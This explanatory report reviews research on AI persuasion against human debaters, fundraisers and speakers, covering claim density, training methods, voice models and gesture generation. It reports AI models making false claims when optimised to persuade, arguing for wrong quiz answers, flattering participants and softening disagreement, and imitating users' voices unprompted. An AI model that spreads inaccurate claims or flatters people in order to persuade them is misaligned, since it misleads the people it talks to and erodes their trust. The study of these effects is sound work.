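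The estimated difference in effect on opinion between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points. So at equal length and speed, AI was about as persuasive as elite debaters who had prepared for weeks. The unrestricted AI's lead over them depended on its extra words, the shorter wait or both.

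Some of that lead may come from the chat software. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while the other person was writing. A campaigner at their own desk could paste in a prepared answer within seconds. The debaters also typed only about 34 words a minute, much slower than people normally talk, so the lead may not hold in spoken conversation.

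### Claim density and its rivals

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's extra words help mainly because they contain more facts. They measure this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. "The number 9 takes 40 minutes to reach the hospital" would count as a claim, but "the buses are hopeless" hardly would. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and slowed AI about 12. The debaters made roughly three before coaching and between four and five afterwards.

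Across the human groups and AI versions in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The fit uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between human and AI persuaders.

Listeners' ratings also support this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7 points. They rated the slowed version as more human-like.

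The 89 percent describes only a small number of group averages. Individual listeners vary far more, for reasons that have nothing to do with claims. The slowed AI fits the pattern poorly. Between the uncoached debaters and the unrestricted AI, each doubling of the number of claims went with about 1.7 more points. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have beaten them by about two points, but it only tied. The coached debaters may have picked better facts or used something the count leaves out, such as a story from their own lives.

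The slowing experiment cannot show which part of throughput matters, because it changed length, delay and claim density together. A long reply may seem expert regardless of its content, and the listener may stop paying attention during a 92-second wait. A long reply also has room to address every worry the listener has raised, which would add claims even if people were persuaded by having their worries answered rather than by the number of claims.

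Confident wording may also help explain Claude's lead. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did. When they tested five features of the persuaders' language together, this was the only one that reliably accounted for part of Claude's lead; the total number of words did not. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so confident wording cannot be the whole explanation either. An experiment could separate these possibilities by having an AI send long replies with few facts to some listeners and short, factual replies without delay to others.

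### How models become more persuasive

The instruction to rely on information came from an earlier and larger project by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), examined what makes one AI system more persuasive than another, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. It also found that conversation persuades better than a single message, a question that the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues had left open. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more.

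The researchers then varied the systems themselves and checked the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

| Change to the AI system | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
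| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 62 percent of claims accurate instead of 78, for the newer GPT-4o |

Scale means the computing power that developers spend on a model's initial training, when it learns from a large body of text. Greater scale made models more persuasive, but later training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be equal in scale. The researchers' trend line suggests that a hundredfold increase in scale would add only 3.2 points. Among the commercial models, which companies had trained in different ways, scale did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

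The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made no reliable difference to persuasion. A better method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The Zurich team had chosen its Reddit replies in much the same way, but its judge had not been trained on measured changes of opinion.

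Choosing replies this way raised the effect of two openly available Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one, which can run on a good laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a different pattern when a small model wrote persuasive texts. Training it to imitate persuasive examples helped, but further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing. They had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, which may have left more for the good examples to repair. They also adjusted the model itself, whereas the *Science* team had its model write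 several replies and picked one. How much each method helps probably depends on how well the model argued beforehand.

Instructing a model takes far fewer resources than training it. The *Science* team compared a simple request to be as persuasive as possible with instructions based on particular theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple request. Deep canvassing, the method used in the doorstep conversations in Miami, also did worse, perhaps because it depends on the persuader having personal experiences to share.

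Personal information helped very little. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on these along with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. Because the study had so many participants, it is much better evidence than the ten-minute debates with GPT-4. A profile may add little because the persuader already learns a lot from what the listener writes.

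The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective options would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 16 percent under average conditions.

### False claims

Across all the *Science* experiments, the fact-checker rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive systems were less accurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, suggests that a model that has to keep adding claims may run out of well-established facts and turn to weaker ones. If so, the errors are a side effect of saying more and do not make the argument more persuasive.

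A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one, as long as the listener cannot tell the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a Llama model told to make up information was no more persuasive than when it was asked for facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, systems that made more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

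In the quiz experiment, where listeners knew something about the subject, Claude was more persuasive when it promoted the right answer. Quiz takers answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly without a persuader, 82.4 percent when Claude promoted the right answer and 55.1 percent when it promoted the wrong one. Claude corrected about two in five of the mistakes people would have made alone and spoiled about one in five of their correct answers. The loss of 15 points was still larger than the gain of 12, because there were many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

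That advantage can vanish when the questions are harder. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used puzzles on which people did no better than guessing. Participants discussed five of them with an AI adviser that had always been right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. When they did not see the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

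In a debate, the opponent can expose a false claim within minutes. A private conversation has no opponent, so a persuader, whether human or AI, loses little by being wrong unless the listener already knows the claim is false. In the experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

### Donations and petitions

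Campaigns and charities usually want people to act as well as agree. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. AppcoUK's team had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Afterwards, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

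The canvassers raised 6.4 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and Claude raised 17.2 pence more. Claude's effect was nearly three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from almost nothing to about 13 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between them is more certain. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated more.

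Canvassers like these normally meet donors in person, and the firm's past donors gave an average of about £36. In a typed chat, the canvassers could not use their voices or faces, and nobody had to decide whether to give a significant sum. The result is strong evidence that Claude is better at raising small donations by text, but much weaker evidence about who would do better on a doorstep.

Signing a petition takes more effort than donating a bonus. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. A conversation with AI raised the share who did this by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The petitions' topics included nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare.

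Information had been the best way to change opinions, but it was the weakest of eight strategies for gaining signatures. In the first experiment, the AI systems that participants said they learned most from also changed their opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but learning had almost no correlation with signatures (−0.15). This may be because someone who opposes a petition needs a reason to change their mind, while a supporter may only need prompting to open the website. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, five more than information about the issue did.

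Claim density may therefore explain less of Claude's success with donations than of AI's success with opinions. Claude was told to use facts about what a gift would achieve rather than about the issue in general. Listeners also rated Claude well above the canvassers on techniques it had not been told to use. The largest gap, 15 points out of 100, was in helping listeners form a definite plan to give.

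### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, the researchers questioned some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. At that rate, a nine-point shift in opinion would shrink to between three and four points.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the listeners from their experiments with experts, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The effects had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a human or an AI. Participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after it, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

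The effects of the doorstep conversations in Miami seem to have lasted better, since voters were still more accepting of transgender people three months later. But those conversations concerned feelings about a group rather than agreement with a policy, so the comparison can't show whether meeting in person was the reason.

An AI system could talk to the same person every week at little cost, if that person were willing to listen without being paid. Researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations would keep people from returning to their earlier opinions. Repetition could also make the AI less persuasive, as it did for Claude over just ten quiz questions once people had caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

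## Speaking aloud

In typed chat, much of AI systems' lead over people comes from writing faster. Speech has to be slow enough for a listener to follow, so an AI that talks says about as many words a minute as a person does. Speech models can now answer within a second and sound frightened or sarcastic on request, but in 2026 tests they often misjudged pauses and ignored a speaker's tone. In 2024, OpenAI found spoken conversations with GPT-4o less persuasive than conversations with people. Several other experiments show that AI voices can change opinions, but none compared them with human persuaders.

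### How a machine produces speech

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the three designs that ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through. In the original, cascaded design, a separate text-to-speech program read the language model's reply aloud and had to work out the prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses) mostly from the text. The paramedic in the council chamber pauses before "nine" because the whole speech has led up to that number, but a text-to-speech program may treat it like any other number.

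A person or a language model can help a voice generator by adding tags that describe how to say a line. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) used tags such as "crying" and "sarcastically" with an ElevenLabs voice generator. They produced three short clips with a marked emotion, each matched with a calm or sincere version of the same words. Five listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgements of the marked clips and in 4 of 15 judgements of the plain versions. Synthetic speech can therefore convey a strong emotion for a sentence or two, but holding an audience's attention for twenty minutes requires finer control.

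ChatGPT's next design, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single speech-to-speech model. Such a model can learn prosody from recordings and adjust its delivery to the user's tone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model behind it responded in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people do in conversation. But it still took turns, relying on a small separate program called a turn detector, which listened for silence to decide when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that a detector that triggers too early cuts the user off, while one that triggers too late makes the reply feel slow.

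GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex and has no turn detector in its audio path. The model takes in sound continuously and chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait or stop. Moshi, an openly available full-duplex model, shows how this can work. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, it produces one piece of text, either part of a word or a filler that stands for no word, so staying quiet is one of its ordinary outputs.

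GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a stronger language model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives. Uberti and Malkani's team put the audio on a separate path so that a slow web search cannot make the voice stutter. They acknowledge that small talk can fill only a limited wait. In a debate, the quality of a rebuttal would therefore depend on what the stronger model could work out in a few seconds. In September, OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-Live and more control over how the voice speaks (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

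Developers can also copy a particular person's voice. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) made working copies from 20 to 40 seconds of recorded speech. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice unprompted. In response, OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices and added a program that blocks any others. A politician could use a copied voice to give a speech without reading it aloud, as Unikowsky did with his Supreme Court answers. But even with a good speaker's voice, a person or an AI system still has to choose where to slow down and which words to stress to deliver a speech well.

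That choice is easiest in a prepared speech, where the system doesn't have to take turns with anyone. A speechwriter can also generate several recordings and keep the best, as with written drafts, but can't do this in a conversation or debate.

### Pauses and interruptions

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its own earlier product, Advanced Voice Mode, in conversations of five to ten minutes. Participants strongly preferred GPT-Live, including for its turn-taking and how natural it felt. This is good evidence of progress, but the test did not compare GPT-Live with a person.

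Bastani and Modarressi compared several speech systems against what people did in 176 unscripted conversations. They picked moments from these conversations and gave the systems everything up to that point. At some of these moments, a speaker had paused in the middle of a thought and the other person had stayed silent. For example, a canvasser might be talking about the pension age when the listener says, "I'd support it, but my brother", then stops to think. A good canvasser waits for the objection.

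The commercial systems stayed silent during no more than 2 percent of these pauses. The typical pause lasted just under a second, but OpenAI's GPT Realtime began talking after about one second, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live after 2.7 and xAI's Grok Voice after 3.9. Most replies therefore started after the person had resumed speaking, so the system talked over them. Making GPT Realtime wait for 0.5 seconds of silence instead of 0.3 reduced the share of pauses it broke into from 26 to 17 percent.

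OpenAI also offers a turn detector that considers meaning as well as silence. With the detector set to wait longest, GPT Realtime spoke during only 6 percent of the pauses, but it usually spoke anyway, typically six seconds after the person had started talking again. The two full-duplex models in the test stayed silent more often, Moshi at 39 percent of the pauses and NVIDIA's PersonaPlex at 22 percent.

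These figures partly reflect Bastani and Modarressi's setup for the commercial systems, which required the model to reply whenever the turn detector reported the end of a turn. The standard is also strict, since another person might reasonably have murmured something where the original listener said nothing. Still, developers commonly build voice agents with silence detectors, and an agent that talks over a listener's objection can't respond to it.

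Once the systems started talking, they went on for too long. GPT Realtime and Gemini talked for more than three times as long as the person had at the same point, and Grok for 1.4 times as long. The commercial systems correctly answered 41 to 60 percent of questions about facts from the first 30 seconds of the conversation, even though they had received the earlier conversation as text. A text model with the transcript answered 97 percent correctly, although a different AI judge marked its answers. An AI canvasser with this weakness might lose track of details a person mentioned a minute earlier.

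Good speakers also need to recognise when something calls for a response. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, played 40 spoken monologues to full-duplex models and changed one sentence at a time. The sentence was neutral, asked the model a question, made a false claim or mentioned something dangerous the speaker was about to do. One model, PersonaPlex, started talking after 34 percent of the questions but only 7 percent of the false claims, which was slightly less often than after neutral sentences. Asking it beforehand to interrupt if it heard anything wrong made almost no difference.

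A debater can usually wait for the opponent to finish, so a reluctance to interrupt may not matter much. The models' replies are more worrying. Peng and colleagues left ten seconds of silence after the false claim, and only about one in seven replies from Moshi and PersonaPlex challenged it. Many of the others carried on with the topic as if the claim were true, which a human opponent could easily exploit.

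The failure to correct may have more to do with these models' small size than with speech. Moshi and PersonaPlex are small compared with the leading language models, while GPT-Live can consult GPT-5.5 before it answers. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Bastani and Modarressi tested GPT-Live, so their results are a poor guide to the best system of late 2026.

### Hearing the tone and acting on it

A human fundraiser who hears "Oh, wonderful, sign me up" in a mocking voice knows the speaker is refusing. Bartelds and colleagues tested whether four commercial speech systems would recognize this too. The systems were GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni, all of which work directly from sound.

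Each system played an agent on a phone call. As a recruiter for a food drive, it spoke to a volunteer who agreed either sincerely or sarcastically. As a bank officer, it checked a transfer of $8,400 with a customer who sounded either calm or frightened. As an emergency dispatcher, it called back somebody who insisted that everything was fine, either calmly or while crying. Another AI system with an ElevenLabs voice played the other person, and its words never named the emotion.

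The systems acted on the speaker's words rather than the tone in 119 of 120 calls. All four signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time and ended every call with the crying caller. Three of the four could usually identify the emotion in a clip when Bartelds and colleagues asked about it directly, but they did not act on it during the calls.

Telling the systems not to rely on words alone helped in some situations. With that instruction, Gemini referred the frightened bank customer to a colleague or supervisor in all five calls, and GPT Realtime 2 did so in four. A similar instruction barely changed the recruitment calls, where Gemini turned down the sarcastic volunteer once in five calls and the other systems never did. With only five calls per condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be an accident.

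This weakness probably matters more when a speaker is seeking commitments than when they are trying to change opinions. A recruiter who misses sarcasm will count on volunteers who don't show up. Missing such cues may matter less in an argument about policy, because a listener who disagrees will often say why. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study of video conversations in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make the persuader more effective. If that holds more widely, an AI system may be able to change people's minds even if it listens poorly.

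### Twelve minutes of talking

The average length of a reply gives an estimate of how long the AI's side of a typical typed conversation would take to say aloud. This estimate is an inference, not an experimental result, and assumes a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a listener.

> 6 replies × 294 words = 1,764 words
>
> 1,764 words ÷ 150 words a minute = about 12 minutes

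The typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so an AI system reading the same replies aloud would leave the listener only about two of those minutes. Each reply would be a two-minute monologue. People can skim a long message on a screen or return to a figure they missed, but they have to listen to speech at the speaker's pace.

Human persuaders, by contrast, can say more by speaking than by typing. Elite debaters needed 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, and at the same assumed speaking pace they could have said nearly 240 words in that time.

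| Time to deliver six replies | Typed | Spoken at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| AI (294 words each) | A few seconds | 11.8 minutes |
| Elite debater (54 words each) | 9.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

A speaking AI therefore loses most of the speed advantage it has in text. It could talk faster, but so could the debater, and the listener's ability to follow limits them both.

Real conversations are slower still. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 616 people in which participants talked with GPT-4o for an average of 10.4 minutes and 1,310 words, or about 126 words a minute counting both speakers. At this rate, a speaker could say only 1,764 words in 14 minutes, the length of a typical typed conversation, even if the listener never spoke.

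An AI system might still make more checkable claims in the same number of words. In the typed chats, the slowed AI made about one every 30 words, compared with about one every 60 for the coached debaters. If those rates held in speech at 150 words a minute, the AI would make about five claims a minute and the debaters about two and a half.

But the extra claims did not make the slowed AI more persuasive than the debaters, and including so many facts may work even less well in speech. Speakers tend to repeat themselves to help listeners keep track, which leaves less room for new information. However, once the debaters could talk freely, they might be limited by how much they know and how fast they think. An AI system can recall statistics instantly, though it may get them wrong.

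AI's lead over elite debaters would probably shrink a great deal in spoken conversation and might disappear. AI would probably keep some of its lead over ordinary people, who were much less persuasive than the debaters.

### Experiments with spoken persuasion

OpenAI made the clearest comparison between AI and human voices before releasing GPT-4o's voice feature in 2024. More than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races either listened to a recorded message or had a spoken conversation, with GPT-4o or a person as the speaker. OpenAI measured changes in which party they would hypothetically prefer. The AI's recordings had 78 percent of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65 percent. A week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8 percent for conversations and −0.72 percent for recordings.

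Percentages like these can make a small gap look large. If the human conversations had moved preferences by four points, for example, the AI's would have moved them by 2.6. OpenAI's experiment also dates from 2024, so it does not show whether AI voices are still less persuasive than people. Even GPT-4o later became more persuasive in typed conversation, and current speech models can draw on much stronger language models.

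Frantzi and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, and a separate program to produce the voice. They asked British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants then talked with the model, which either had instructions to hold one of these views or had no assigned view. A control group recorded their own opinions without talking to an AI. The model had no instructions to persuade and had to keep its replies under about 100 words.

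| Model's assigned view | Change compared with the control group (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| No assigned view | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

The largest effect is equivalent to almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as typed conversations with GPT-4o moved British opinion on policy issues. The comparison is rough because Frantzi and colleagues studied a single topic and used a control group that had no conversation. It still suggests that GPT-4o's arguments persuaded people who heard them instead of reading them.

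Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the model was more persuasive when its assigned view matched its own leanings. Its behaviour supports this. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it directly addressed the reasons given by 83 percent of the participants who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it did so for only 25 percent, and it hedged and changed the subject more often.

The opinion changes are less clear, because the model with no assigned view also moved people towards "not far enough". Compared with those conversations, the instruction to argue "not far enough" added 0.59 points and the instruction to argue "too far" added 0.75 in the other direction, so the two instructions were about equally effective by that measure. The model's leanings may have pushed every conversation towards "not far enough", helping that side and hindering the other.

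Ratings of persuasiveness were again a poor guide to changes of opinion. An AI judge found that in most conversations, the model flattered participants or softened its disagreement to avoid a challenge. Participants in those conversations enjoyed them more and rated the model as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other participants' did.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test with a newer model in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had 24 people talk with GPT-5, which argued against their initial position over four exchanges. These conversations moved their opinions reliably further than conversations about an unrelated topic did. However, the participants could see a transcript as they talked, so some of the effect may have come from reading. The group was also too small for a useful comparison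 of speech with text.

None of these experiments tests a current speech model against expert human speakers. Frantzi and colleagues say that few studies compare voice agents with people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future research and say that people could be either more or less persuasive when they talk. The obvious next step is to repeat the contest with the elite debaters over the phone, giving both sides equal speaking time.

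### What the voice adds

Experiments can also change the voice while keeping the speaker's instructions the same. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) tested prosody this way, with 212 people and an automated shopping assistant that recommended a camera. It compared text, a standard synthetic voice and a voice whose prosody reflected what the customer already knew. For example, if a customer has asked for a light camera, the assistant might stress "waterproof" in "this one is light and waterproof", because only that word is new.

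The voice with fitted prosody produced a more favourable attitude to the camera brand than text did. Customers found the voice more human-like and its advice more personal, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the difference. The reported advantage is over text, so it doesn't show that fitted prosody is better than an ordinary synthetic voice. Liking a brand is also a modest test of persuasion. But the result suggests that stress and rhythm can matter even when a voice expresses no strong emotion.

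*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a far larger experiment, in which 4,300 people had phone conversations about politics with AI agents. The agents all used the same instructions but were randomly given either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. With human speakers, it is hard to separate the effect of the voice from that of the argument, because men and women tend to argue differently. With AI agents, the researchers could change the voice without changing the argument.

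Male- and female-sounding voices were equally persuasive overall. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, while male-sounding voices showed no similar drop. A human speaker has to argue against such prejudice in her own voice, but a campaign using AI could give each argument the kind of voice listeners expect, much as Above the Law feared clients would do in court.

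## Face, gesture and physical presence

Many people expect AI speakers to be less persuasive than humans because a synthetic voice has no face, hands or body in the room. This expectation combines three claims, each of which may be true: that AI cannot produce convincing expressions and gestures, that these add a great deal to persuasion, and that they work only when a living, feeling person produces them.

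Lacking a body seriously limits an AI speaker only if facial expression and gesture add a great deal to persuasion, and AI either cannot produce them or gets no benefit from producing them. Whether a living person has to be behind them is mainly a question of sincerity, separate from how well software can produce them.

In clips of around ten seconds, the best gesture software now produces movement about as convincing as that of recorded people, but it is unclear whether its gestures fit the meaning of the words as well as people's do. The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Seeing a speaker seems to help only slightly in changing opinions, while being in the same room seems to help much more in getting somebody to agree to a request.

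### How software turns speech into movement

The paramedic who spoke up for the ambulance station might chop the air on each stressed word, which researchers call a beat gesture. Pointing towards the city is a deictic gesture. Closing a hand around an imaginary torch is iconic, because it depicts the object. Holding the hands far apart for "thirty-one minutes" and close together for "nine" is metaphoric, because it shows time as distance. Software can time beat gestures by following the rhythm of the voice, but it has to take some account of what the words mean to produce the others.

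Most gesture software learns from motion capture, which records the positions of a person's joints while they talk. BEAT2, a widely used dataset, has about 60 hours of speech and movement from 25 people. A trained system takes in new speech, often with a transcript, and predicts how each joint should move.

*Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (Milkin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that generate gestures to accompany speech. EMAGE compresses recorded movement into separate sets of short patterns for the face, hands, upper body and lower body, then chooses patterns that suit the speech. SemTalk generates rhythmic movement throughout and adds a meaningful gesture wherever it estimates that the words warrant one.

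Other systems search a library of recorded gestures for one that suits the sentence. *Semantic Motion Anchors* (2026) describes a search based on what a gesture means. Sixteen raters compared the resulting animations with those from an older search method. They preferred the new ones 65 percent of the time for how well they fit the meaning and 54 percent of the time for naturalness, though the naturalness result could easily be chance.

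People often begin a gesture slightly before the word it illustrates, so software that generates gestures benefits from having the upcoming words. It can process a prepared speech in full beforehand, but in a debate it may have to gesture before its reply is complete. *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* (2026) describes a system that uses only the speech it has already received. Fifteen raters scored how well its gestures kept time with the voice at 4.3 out of 5, the highest of four systems. Keeping time is easier than illustrating words, though, because a rhythmic gesture can follow the voice without anticipating the next phrase. A model that generates speech and full-body movement together, like the one in *Motion-Omni* (2026), could in principle plan both at once.

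Many talking avatars are much simpler. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, built Deskmate, a program that adds an animated character to ChatGPT's or Grok's voice mode. It sets the character's mouth and expression from the loudness of the voice and sudden changes in it. It doesn't recognise any words, so the mouth can open at the right moment but the expression can't respond to what a sentence means. Companies also offer animated characters as companions. xAI added 3D characters to its Grok app in July 2025, and Razer announced a 5.5-inch desktop hologram in January 2026.

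### Generated gestures against recorded people

Raters find it hard to judge whether a gesture fits the speech. If a figure moves smoothly, they tend to say that its gestures match the words, even when the software ignored the words. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2025) reviewed 26 papers on gesture systems and found that none had corrected for this tendency.

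Their own test removes the problem by holding the movement constant. A rater watches the same animation twice, once with its own sentence and once with another sentence in the same voice, and picks the video where the movement fits better. Gestures that would suit any sentence equally well score about 50 out of 100. Recorded human movement scored only 74, because many human gestures would also fit a different sentence.

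Nagy and colleagues tested six systems this way, and separately asked raters to judge realism with the sound off. More than 600 people made over 16,000 comparisons. Four of the six systems looked nearly as realistic as the recordings, with expected win rates of 41 to 46 percent against them. In a 2022 contest described in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), raters had already found some synthetic movement more human-like than motion capture. The six systems did much worse on fit to speech. The best two scored about 60 and three close to 50, although developers of five of the six had earlier reported results near or above the human level.

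The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026) adds a newer model, trained on a different collection of recordings called Seamless Interaction, that did much better.

| Source of movement | Realism rating, sound off | Fit to speech (50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 1118 | 74 |
| Seamless model | 1112 | 75 |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 50 |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 60 |
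| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 61 |

The realism ratings work like chess ratings, so the six-point gap between the recordings and the Seamless model means raters would prefer the model's movement in about 49 percent of comparisons. DiffuseStyleGesture looked far less human than ConvoFusion but its gestures fitted the speech better, so a system can do well on fit even if it does poorly on realism.

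This result is striking, but a good public speaker would set a higher standard. The people in BEAT2 vary in how expressive they are, and the recordings contain errors such as awkward fingers. The clips lasted seven to twelve seconds, which is too short to show whether an avatar would start to look mechanical over a twenty-minute speech. BEAT2 also has no record of where people looked, and its lip movements are inaccurate, so the researchers covered the faces with white masks and the test did not assess facial expression.

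The score also does not separate rhythm from meaning, a distinction Milkin and colleagues examined in October 2026. They chose 15 ten-second stretches of speech in which the original speakers made many iconic, metaphoric and deictic gestures. They then asked 101 people to rate the recordings and four systems' versions. The recordings scored highest on all five scales. Their lead was especially large for how well the gestures matched the content and smallest for variety of movement.

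The researchers also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify what each system did when the speaker had made a meaningful gesture. On average, the systems substituted a beat gesture 56 to 74 percent of the time. An avatar giving the paramedic's speech might therefore chop the air when it should be holding the torch.

These findings do not settle how well the best software matches gestures to meaning. Milkin and colleagues did not test the Seamless model, and they asked raters directly how well the gestures matched the content, the method that Nagy and colleagues had criticised. Across the generated clips, ratings for timing and content had a correlation of 0.97, so people may have been reporting one general impression. That objection applies less to the classifier's results, though the classifier may mislabel gestures. A fair comparison would need to show how often it labels the original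 speakers' gestures as beats.

AI can therefore already produce convincing hand and arm movements in short clips. It may still be unable to produce convincing gestures that carry meaning, and nobody seems to have tested its movements over a whole speech.

### Robots on stage

A robot gestures with motorized arms that may have different proportions from a person's and fewer joints, and it must keep its balance and avoid hitting itself. *RoboGesture* (2026) describes a system that generates gestures for humanoid robots in real time. Raters preferred its movements to those of every rival system they saw for rhythm, fit to meaning and physical plausibility. The comparison was with other software, so it doesn't show how close the robot came to a person.

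Viewer ratings suggest that robots' gestures still need improvement. In *Vision-Language System using Open-Source LLMs for Gestures in Medical Interpreter Robots* (2026), 26 people watched videos of a robot that gestured while a speaker asked for consent or gave instructions. They rated it 5.78 out of 10 for human-likeness and 5.20 for how well its movements reflected the speech. An earlier method scored 5.24 and 4.76.

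Robots have nonetheless begun to appear as speakers. Humanoids were on the programme at the Web Summit technology conference in November 2026, where one from the Chinese company Agibot mocked the company's competitors Tesla, Figure and Unitree (Koetsier, 2026, *Robot Trash Talk At Web Summit As Agibot Disses Tesla, Figure, Unitree*). In a more formal setting in October 2022, the robot artist Ai-Da gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in London, answering questions that members had submitted in advance.

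Other robots show what the hardware can do, though they don't give speeches. Vătu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* that the Yansyn-X2 can cry during an emotional conversation. In December 2026, a US$89,000 humanoid was walking and talking on the streets of New York, according to CNA's *US$89,000 humanoid AI robot hits the streets of New York* (2026).

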